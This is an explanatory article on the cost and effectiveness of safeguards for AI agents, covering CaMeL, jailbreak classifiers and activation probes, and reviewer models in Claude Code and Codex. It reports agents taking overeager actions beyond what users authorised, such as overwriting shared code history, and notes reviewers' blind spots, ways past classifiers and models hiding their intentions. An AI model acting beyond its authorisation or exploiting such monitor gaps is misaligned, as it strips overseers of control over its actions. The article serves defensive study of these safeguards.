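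Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Before it receives any tool results, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs to extract a value, such as the address in the notes. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and carries those labels over to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy. In the example, if the recipient had no right to read the document, the interpreter would stop the email or ask the user to confirm.

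CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that includes planted attacks. At the median, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as ordinary tool calling.

Both designs use separate calls and leave cached text unchanged, but the token figures don't convert directly into dollars. The privileged model's long instructions are the same every time, so they can come from the cache, while calls to the quarantined model may be too short to cache. If nothing were cached in either system, the bill would be about 2.8 times as high.

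Quarantined reading can also cost less than adding a page directly to the agent's context. A 10,000-token web page added directly costs 12,500 units at once and 1,000 more on every later step. If a separate model at the same price reads the page with a 500-token instruction and returns 300 tokens, the initial cost is about 12,400 units, including adding the answer to the agent's context, and each later step costs only 30 more. Claude Code's subagents, which work in their own contexts and report back, can save tokens this way. They don't provide the security of the dual-model pattern, because the main agent reads their reports, which can repeat a planted instruction.

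CaMeL suits tasks that the privileged model can plan in advance. A coding agent usually has to read a file before it can plan a change. To work under CaMeL, it would need to treat the user's own files as trusted, and code written by strangers would still pose a problem.

### Low cost does not make a safeguard effective

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) tested eleven defences on six small open models. It measured how often the models answered unsafe requests, how often they refused ordinary ones and how much computation each defence added. The table shows five of the defences. Without a defence, the models refused 1.6–2.8% of ordinary requests.

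| Defence | How it works | Change in unsafe requests answered, percentage points | Ordinary requests refused outright | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | rejects text with an unusual sequence of words | 0.1 to 3.5 fewer | 43–45% | very little |
| Self-Reminder | adds an instruction to behave responsibly | from 4.5 fewer to 3.5 more | 0.4–2.8% | few extra output tokens |
| Llama Guard | a separate model checks the answer | from 4.0 fewer to 2.0 more | 2.0–3.2% on five models | among the largest increases in input tokens |
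| SmoothLLM | answers several altered copies of the request | 0.1 to 4.0 fewer | 1.6–4.7% | over 400% more time and energy on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Self-Defend | the model examines the request before answering | 6.0 to 29.5 fewer | 4–68% | some extra output tokens |

How much computation a defence used had little to do with how well it worked. SmoothLLM used the most and barely reduced the number of unsafe answers. Self-Defend prevented far more of them with less computation, but it made one model refuse two thirds of ordinary requests. The perplexity filter used almost no computation but blocked more than two fifths of ordinary requests on every model. Zhang and colleagues still recommend such filters as a default for general assistants because they preserve accuracy on reasoning tests, but that advice is hard to accept when so many ordinary requests are refused.

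The comparison is unfair to SmoothLLM in one respect, because it was designed to counter attacks that add strange strings of characters to a request, and these unsafe requests were plain questions. The models were also small and answered in a chat, so the results are weak evidence about modern agents.

Caching would also change SmoothLLM's cost in an agent, because the cost would depend on which text it altered. If it made ten copies of the typical step and altered characters throughout the context, none of the copies could use the cache, and the step would cost about 86 times as much as normal. Altering only the newest tool result would let every copy read the same cached history and reduce the cost to about ten times normal, but it would miss an attack hidden in earlier text.

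Instructions have limits as a safeguard. Self-Reminder, for example, is fixed text, so an agent could read it from the cache for almost nothing, but three of the five models tested answered more unsafe requests with it than without it. Zhang and Yang's tests with rejected text showed that warnings at the end of the context have the same weakness.

Developers can give an appended warning more authority by sending it as a developer or system message. OpenAI's models give developer messages more weight than user messages, and Codex uses them to send changes to its permission rules. LiteLLM, which makes software that relays requests to model providers, reports that in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 became the first model to accept system messages in the middle of a conversation. The model can still ignore these messages, so Codex also uses a sandbox to block forbidden commands from its own shell tool.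 Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox tools that users connect from other suppliers, so those tools have to provide their own protection.

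## Detectors that reuse the model's own computation

A safeguard that leaves the agent's cache intact can still be expensive if it sends everything the agent reads to another model. Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, originally worked this way. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the company cut its computing cost by more than 95%, partly by reusing numbers the main model already produces.

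### A separate model that reads everything

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, placed two classifiers around Claude. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. Both are language models that Anthropic trained on examples another model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that extract detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

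The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, none of whom got detailed answers to all ten target questions. It also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for Anthropic to ship it, whatever it cost to run. A later version, built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost by 23.7%.

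The cost figure is an estimate from list prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The input classifier accounted for about 97% of the extra cost because it reprocessed all the input, while the output classifier processed only the answer.

For an agent, the added cost depends heavily on whether the input classifier keeps its own cache. The 23.7% implies that the classifier's cost per token was about 27% of Claude's. At that rate, the two classifiers would add about 25% to the cost of a typical step if the input classifier could read the history from its own cache, but would more than triple the cost if it had to process the history again at every step.

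### From 150% to 3.5%

Further testing exposed two ways past these classifiers. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have Claude disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It cost 50% more than the old system because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers too, replacing a smaller one.

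Caching made this design feasible. The exchange classifier checks the answer in batches while Claude is still writing, and each check has to take the whole conversation into account. If it checked after every 50 tokens, an average exchange in Sharma and colleagues' sample would need about a dozen checks. The classifier would process more than 230,000 tokens without a cache, but about 20,000 with one, because it would process each token only once.

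To lower the cost, the researchers built a cascade. A model about a third as expensive reads every exchange and passes roughly 10% to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Because a flag triggers a closer check rather than a refusal, the cheaper model can raise many false alarms without annoying users. Some reviewers of agent actions use the same design. In the final system, a probe replaced the cheaper model.

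| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade led by a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

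A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The counts are small. At the old system's rate, testers would expect to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed over time. The table is good evidence that security did not collapse as the cost fell, but weaker evidence that it improved at every stage.

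The two papers report different refusal rates for the old system, 0.38% and 0.073%, because they measured different things. Sharma and colleagues counted extra refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations, so their 0.38% amounts to 19 conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their own version of the old design to guard Claude Sonnet 3.7. It covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones, and they set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. In its first week on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries.

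The apparent progress depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Against a baseline of 0.073%, the drop is 32%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

This history only partly fits the claim that developers drop costly safeguards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the original system's overhead and refusals limited its use. But Anthropic apparently ran the exchange classifier on production traffic even though it cost 50% more, and made the defence cheaper afterwards. The company had also publicly committed to limiting this kind of misuse. The case therefore shows what one developer would pay for a safeguard it had promised, but is weaker evidence about optional safeguards.

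### How the probe works

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The server needs them to compute the next layer and normally discards them afterwards. The probe joins the lists from all layers into one long list, *ψₜ*, for the token at position *t*, and computes a score:

*zₜ* = *W* · *ψₜ* + *b*

*W* is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the score *z* into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%.

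A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores of 16 consecutive tokens:

*sₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ*₋₁ + … + *zₜ*₋₁₅) / 16

In live use, an exponential moving average replaces this window. It gives recent tokens more weight and lets the server store one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

Training has a further difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to judge every token as it arrives. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared paragraph towards 50%. The researchers instead weighted the error at each position:

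loss = Σ *wₜ* × error*ₜ*, with *wₜ* proportional to exp(*sₜ* / *τ*)

They set *τ*, which controls how sharply the weights differ, to 1. If three positions have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3, the last one gets 99.5% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore has little effect on the loss. If one position in a harmless exchange gets a high score by mistake, it dominates the loss, and training pushes that score down. This suits a system in which one high score can stop the whole answer.

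The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It missed fewer attacks than the cheaper model in the two-stage cascade and almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either model did. When the probe used activations from all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It did worse with fewer layers.

When the probe flags an exchange, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads it, and the system combines the two scores:

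final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's moderately positive one. If the probe gives 4 instead, the result is 0.85. The combination works better than either detector alone because their errors overlap less than those of two separate language models. For the offline comparisons, the researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to measure success, which inflates the results slightly, but equal weights did almost as well.

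### Why checking 5.5% of traffic costs so little

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to illustrate how much computation a probe adds. The probe reads 4,096 activations in each of 46 layers and needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion, 21,000 times as many as the probe, and the guarded model, with 27 billion parameters, needs about 54 billion. Running the small model on every token would add about 15% to the guarded model's computation, while the probe adds less than 0.001%.

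The average cost of a cascade is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one, and *f* the share of traffic that needs both. In Anthropic's trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In the Gemma example, that makes 0.055 × 8 billion = 440 million operations per token on average, or 0.8% of the guarded model's work. Anthropic estimates roughly 1% for its own system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. It doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

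The formula also explains the last saving in the table. In the two-stage cascade, the cheap model cost a third as much as the expensive one and escalated 10%, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of using the expensive model on everything. With the probe, the total was about 0.055, an eighth as much. The cascade explains less of the earlier 5.4-fold saving. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated Haiku 4.5 classifier alone.

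A long agent session would probably raise these percentages, because the classifier may have no cache of the agent's history when the probe escalates a step. With an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as the classifier, one such check would cost 6.0 cents at list prices, nearly twice the cost of a typical step. If 5.5% of steps needed a check, checks would add an average of about 0.33 cents per step, or 10%. That is far cheaper than having Haiku check every step, but well above 1%. Providers pay their own computing costs instead of list prices, so their percentage may differ.

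### Reading an answer from the cached conversation

Of the methods that reuse the main model's computation, a linear probe adds the least of its own, and others add slightly more to get a better signal. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on requests about biological weapons. One method retrained a copy of only the main model's last layer as a classifier and shared the rest of the computation. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that would add 25% to the computation. The paper estimates that the retrained layer adds about 4%, but calls this figure illustrative because the model's design is confidential. A probe that used a moving average added almost no computation and matched a separate model that would add 2%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than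 even the smallest separate model, because a dangerous sentence has little effect on the average of a long text.

Developers can also append a question about the conversation and read the model's activations at the end of the question. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes doing this on a temporary copy of the KV cache, which the server then discards, so the agent's own context stays unchanged.

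Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible first words of its answer. A model that has read a harmful request is more likely to begin with "I'm sorry" than with "Sure". The method works in three steps:

1. The server processes the user's prompt as usual and keeps the KV cache.
2. It appends ten short openings, one at a time. Five express agreement and five refusal, and the model computes how probable each one is.
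3. It subtracts the average log-probability of the agreeing openings from that of the refusing ones. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it flags the prompt.

On eight open models, the check took 3 to 15 milliseconds with the cache and 24 to 246 milliseconds without it, which is 5 to 16 times as long. Its accuracy was close to that of dedicated safety models on five public test sets. These scores don't show whether the method could reach a refusal rate as low as 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

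The best openings are often strange, and a developer has to search for them separately on each type of model. On Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, openings written by people did worse than guessing, while openings found by automated search worked well. Openings from reasoning models also transferred poorly to conversational ones. Relying on the model to refuse is not enough, because the models reported by Yang and colleagues gave harmful answers to about 5% of harmful prompts even though they recognised the danger when asked.

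Anthropic has gone further and has Claude write a short assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds an instruction after each response, asking Claude whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it concerns and how urgently a person should look at it. The conversation is already in the KV cache, so Anthropic pays only for the instruction and a few output tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a 1% false positive rate.

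That rate would be too high for blocking, since it means 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, but it can work for choosing which conversations to examine. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not accuracy. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that the method, in use since June 2026, has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The model reads the attacker's text while it writes the assessment, which may be a weakness because an attacker could try to influence both the model and its assessment.

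### Long inputs at Google

Google has also put probes into production in Gemini, informed by the findings of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because ordinary security work looks very similar to an attack. Long inputs made the task harder still, and the test prompts included codebases that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with an attack request somewhere inside.

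| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, learned weights for tokens | 0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe that takes the highest score, 20 parts | 82.1% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate checker | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

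The researchers trained all four probes on short texts only. Averaging the scores hid the attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, while taking the single highest score flagged something in almost every codebase. The selected probe avoids both errors by using the score of the most suspicious short passage. Since the typical agent step carries 119,000 tokens of history, a developer should not rely on a probe's results from short chats.

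The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model check. Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined system uses the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the prompt to Flash when the score falls in between. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide.

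The selected probe missed twice as many attacks as Flash did when a language model had disguised the requests as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic is more optimistic and argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had cautioned that probes might be less robust under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic's later tests found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which supports the optimistic view for its combined system but doesn't show how well the probe would resist attacks on its own.

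Robustness results also go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final system. By July, it had added a new classifier to Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

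### False alarms after the price fell

When a detector adds only about 1% to the cost of running an agent, false alarms can easily become its main drawback. If a detector wrongly stops 0.05% of steps and its errors are independent, an agent has about a 5% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once in 100 steps. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts. If it blocked steps at that rate without a second check, the chance of a wrong stop in 100 steps would be about 50%. Errors probably cluster by subject, so a biologist might run into them every day while most users would never notice them.

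In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The stated reason was to reduce false alarms, not computing costs. Anthropic continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses in areas such as virology and toxicology.

### Who can deploy these detectors

A probe needs the model's activations, which only the operator of the server can read. Anthropic, Google and companies that host an open model can therefore use probes, but a developer who accesses Claude or Gemini through an API can't.

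| Detector | What it needs | Extra cost for the server's operator | Can an API customer build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | the text | 23.7% in Sharma and colleagues' test | yes |
| Linear probe | activations | close to zero | no |
| Retrained last layer | activations and the layer's weights | about 4%, illustrative | no |
| Prefix Probing | probabilities of chosen words | 3–15 milliseconds | only if the API returns them |
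| Self-assessment | another call on the cached conversation | a short instruction and a few output tokens | yes |

Even the methods that customers can use cost them more than they cost the provider, because customers pay for every cached read. A self-assessment on the typical step would cost a customer about 12,400 units, or 88% of the step's price, the same as the cache-sharing safety check described earlier. Prefix Probing, which takes a few milliseconds on the provider's server, would require a customer to make ten calls. Each call would read the cached history again, and together they would cost more than eight typical steps.

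Customers who rent a model therefore depend on the detectors their provider has chosen to build. A probe for questions about weapons won't stop an agent from deleting a customer's database. Customers can still add a text-based cascade, with fixed rules for obvious cases and a small model for the rest, but they have to pay for that model to process the context.

Each probe also works with only one model, because its weights correspond to that model's activations, so an agent that switches between models needs a separate probe for each. Training a new probe takes little compute, but testing it takes a lot of work. Anthropic's final system, for example, went through more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

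A provider may want many probes on each model to detect different dangers. Running 1,000 linear probes of the size in the Gemma example would add only about 0.7% to the guarded model's computation. *GateWatch* (2026) tests 1,000 probes at once, using probes that follow readable logical rules so people can see why one raised an alarm.

### From dangerous questions to dangerous actions

Anthropic and Google developed these probes to detect requests for dangerous knowledge, but an agent can do harm without receiving one. Kramár and colleagues examined only inputs and did not test whether a probe could stop a model partway through a task.

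Research on agents' actions is at an earlier stage. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes on an open 20-billion-parameter model to detect when the model should use a tool. The model failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one, and a probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. This shows that activations contain information about an agent's next action, but a missing tool call is more a reliability problem than a safety problem. The test data also came from the same collection as the training data.

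*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) comes closer to the work of a coding agent. Its probe gave insecure code a higher risk score than the repaired version in 61–67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper leaves testing within a coding agent to future work.

A probe may also respond to what the agent has read instead of what it is about to do. If an agent reads a malicious email and correctly ignores it, the attacker's words still affect its activations. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate monitors for agents that use tools. It cites a study, *Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action*, which reports three negative results for detecting misaligned actions in advance. If that finding holds more widely, a probe could select steps for closer inspection with little extra computation, but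 another check would still have to examine the proposed action.

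## Approval prompts and the reviewer models replacing them

Developers who can't read a model's activations can still ask the user to approve its actions. An approval prompt shows the proposed action and waits for a click. It uses very few tokens because it adds almost nothing to the agent's context. But the user has to stop other work, read a command and judge it, perhaps dozens of times a day, and if they answer too late, the agent's cache expires. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI handed much of this work to reviewer models, which use more computation but interrupt people far less.

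### How users deal with approval prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude sometimes presents before it starts work. Anthropic infers that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

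A high approval rate is weak evidence that people aren't paying attention to the prompts. Most commands that an agent proposes are harmless, so even an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewer model approves about 99% of the actions it checks, a higher share than people approve in Claude Code. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence.

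Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions start in it. Users can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. That share was rising by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

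Many of these rules are far broader than they look. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a language interpreter such as Python or Node. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that a sizable minority of the company's own staff allowed all such commands. One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with its checks turned off.

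Linux users similarly switched off processor protections, but those who followed O'Callahan's advice kept them on wherever they ran untrusted code. A "python" rule, by contrast, applies equally to a harmless test script and to a command that the agent runs after reading an attacker's web page.

Some people choose safeguards according to risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who lets a reviewer model approve routine work but checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production systems. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, the security and legal teams considered skipping permissions too dangerous, but engineers hated watching for prompts. One of them, Kai Zhou, began building a substitute that sent each pending action to a small model. It approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and passed the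 rest to a person over Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released its own version. At least one customer, then, was prepared to pay for extra model calls to get rid of prompts.

### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's version is called auto mode. It began as a trial for customers on the Team plan, reached the Pro plan in May 2026 (Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*) and became an option on three outside cloud platforms in June. Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

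1. Claude Code applies fixed rules, which use no tokens. It allows file reads, searches and other actions that can't change anything, along with whatever the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewer model, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The reviewer answers with a single token, to block or to allow, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
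4. If the answer is to block, the reviewer gets the same input again with a different final instruction, and this time it reasons before it decides.
5. If the reviewer still blocks the action, Claude receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Broad allow-rules would defeat this design in the first step by approving the commands most able to do damage. When the user enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore suspends any rule it recognises as allowing arbitrary code to run, and restores it when the user leaves. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will never be complete.

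Steps 3 and 4 form a cascade, and caching makes the second stage cheap. Both calls begin with the same text and differ only in the last instruction, so the second call reads almost all of its input from the cache the first created. The remaining cost is mainly for reasoning tokens, which only flagged actions require.

A separate safeguard, a probe on Anthropic's servers, scans web pages, files and command output before Claude receives them. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the system adds a warning next to it. This leaves the cache intact, but Claude may ignore the warning. An attacker would have to get past the probe, persuade Claude to act, and then get the action past a reviewer that never saw the attacker's text.

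Auto mode runs two additional checks when Claude hands part of a task to a subagent. It checks Claude's instruction before the subagent starts, because the instruction takes the place of the user's message and everything in it would look authorised to a reviewer that monitored only the subagent. It checks again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has misled it. If the second check flags a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the subagent's report but doesn't discard the report.

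### What the reviewer doesn't get to read

Claude Code gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's other text and the tool results.

The reviewer doesn't see Claude's own words, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A model trying to finish a task might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a reviewer that read this might believe it. Tool results are also left out, which keeps an attacker's text away from the reviewer. If a file tells the agent to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", the reviewer can object without reading the file, because the user never asked for passwords to be sent anywhere.

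The omissions also lose information. If the agent cancels a job named "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this loss after testing the alternatives. The reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions, which go further than the user authorised in an attempt to be helpful, when it was also given Claude's messages and the tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

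The shorter input should also save tokens, since file contents and command output can be very long. But that input no longer matches the agent's context, so the reviewer can't read from the agent's cache and needs its own.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in later versions the reviewer also gets the project's CLAUDE.md file and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a note on whether there is any. If the user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the reviewer treats that as a reason to block a push. But it looks for such restrictions in the transcript at each check, so it can lose them when the transcript is compacted, as the agent can. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

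### Fewer false alarms, more missed dangers

Anthropic tested both stages on real and invented actions. The reviewer at the time was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test set | What the figures measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

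The second stage reviews only actions the first stage flagged. It can release them but can't catch anything the first stage let through, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Here it removed about 95% of the false alarms and made misses on overeager actions about two and a half times as common.

The 17% is based on only 52 actions. If it represents nine of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. No whole number of the 52 actions gives 6.6%, so that figure is probably an average over several runs. Real examples are scarce because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in an actual session and somebody has to notice.

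In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, when a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission prompts, but arguably worse for people who read every prompt carefully.

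In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, because Claude gets the refusal as an ordinary tool result and continues. If each false alarm stopped the agent, even a 0.4% rate would be a nuisance.

Most blocks may well be false alarms. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. Vorwerck reports that roughly 10% of Gusto's session transcripts contained a denial, which Gusto took as evidence that the reviewer was useful. But at a 0.4% false positive rate, false alarms alone would put a denial in about 10% of sessions that were 26 actions long. An engineer at Gusto found the blocks sensible, but the 10% figure doesn't measure how many of them prevented harm.

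Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. On this set, the new reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the results are weak evidence about the overeager behaviour behind the 17%.

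### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more heavily on its sandbox. Inside it, the agent may read files, edit files in certain folders and run local commands without asking. It needs approval only to go outside the sandbox, for instance to reach the network. Auto-review sends these requests to a separate model instead of the user. In the version Trębacz and colleagues describe, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting.

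Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and so needed no review. The reviewer checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. They call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

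The share of reviewed actions can be much higher. On OpenAI's user forum, a customer asked *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, because the reviewer accounted for far more of the workspace's 12,092 monthly turns than the models its staff had selected. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many reviews to widen the sandbox slightly, for example by adding a scratch folder, or to allow precise commands, such as one for running tests. It warns against broad rules for "python" or "curl", which can remove the boundary altogether. Customers therefore need to loosen their settings more carefully than many have so far.

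Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's reads tool outputs and the messages the agent showed the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only commands. That helps it establish where a name or an address came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have written. Trębacz and colleagues tested how many dangerous actions it stopped:

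| Test | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic planted instructions to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Planted instructions of all kinds, including deletions and tampering | 90.2% |
| The hard part of MonitoringBench, a collection of whole agent runs | 96.1% |

The MonitoringBench score counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even though that action might come after the damage. The reviewer judged many of the deletions and tampering it missed too minor to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. OpenAI's 90.3% for overeager actions and Anthropic's 83% don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

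OpenAI measured false alarms on requests that its staff had approved, and the reviewer model also approved 99.1% of them. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials, because people sometimes approve requests without reading them.

Auto-review can check only actions that require leaving the sandbox, so an agent that damages files it is allowed to edit never triggers it. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues add that auto-review offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. Some approval prompts also remain. For example, the user still has to approve access to each desktop application that Codex operates.

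Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews within a turn. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and may deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### People against the reviewer

Whether a reviewer model makes agents safer depends on how well people do the same job. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

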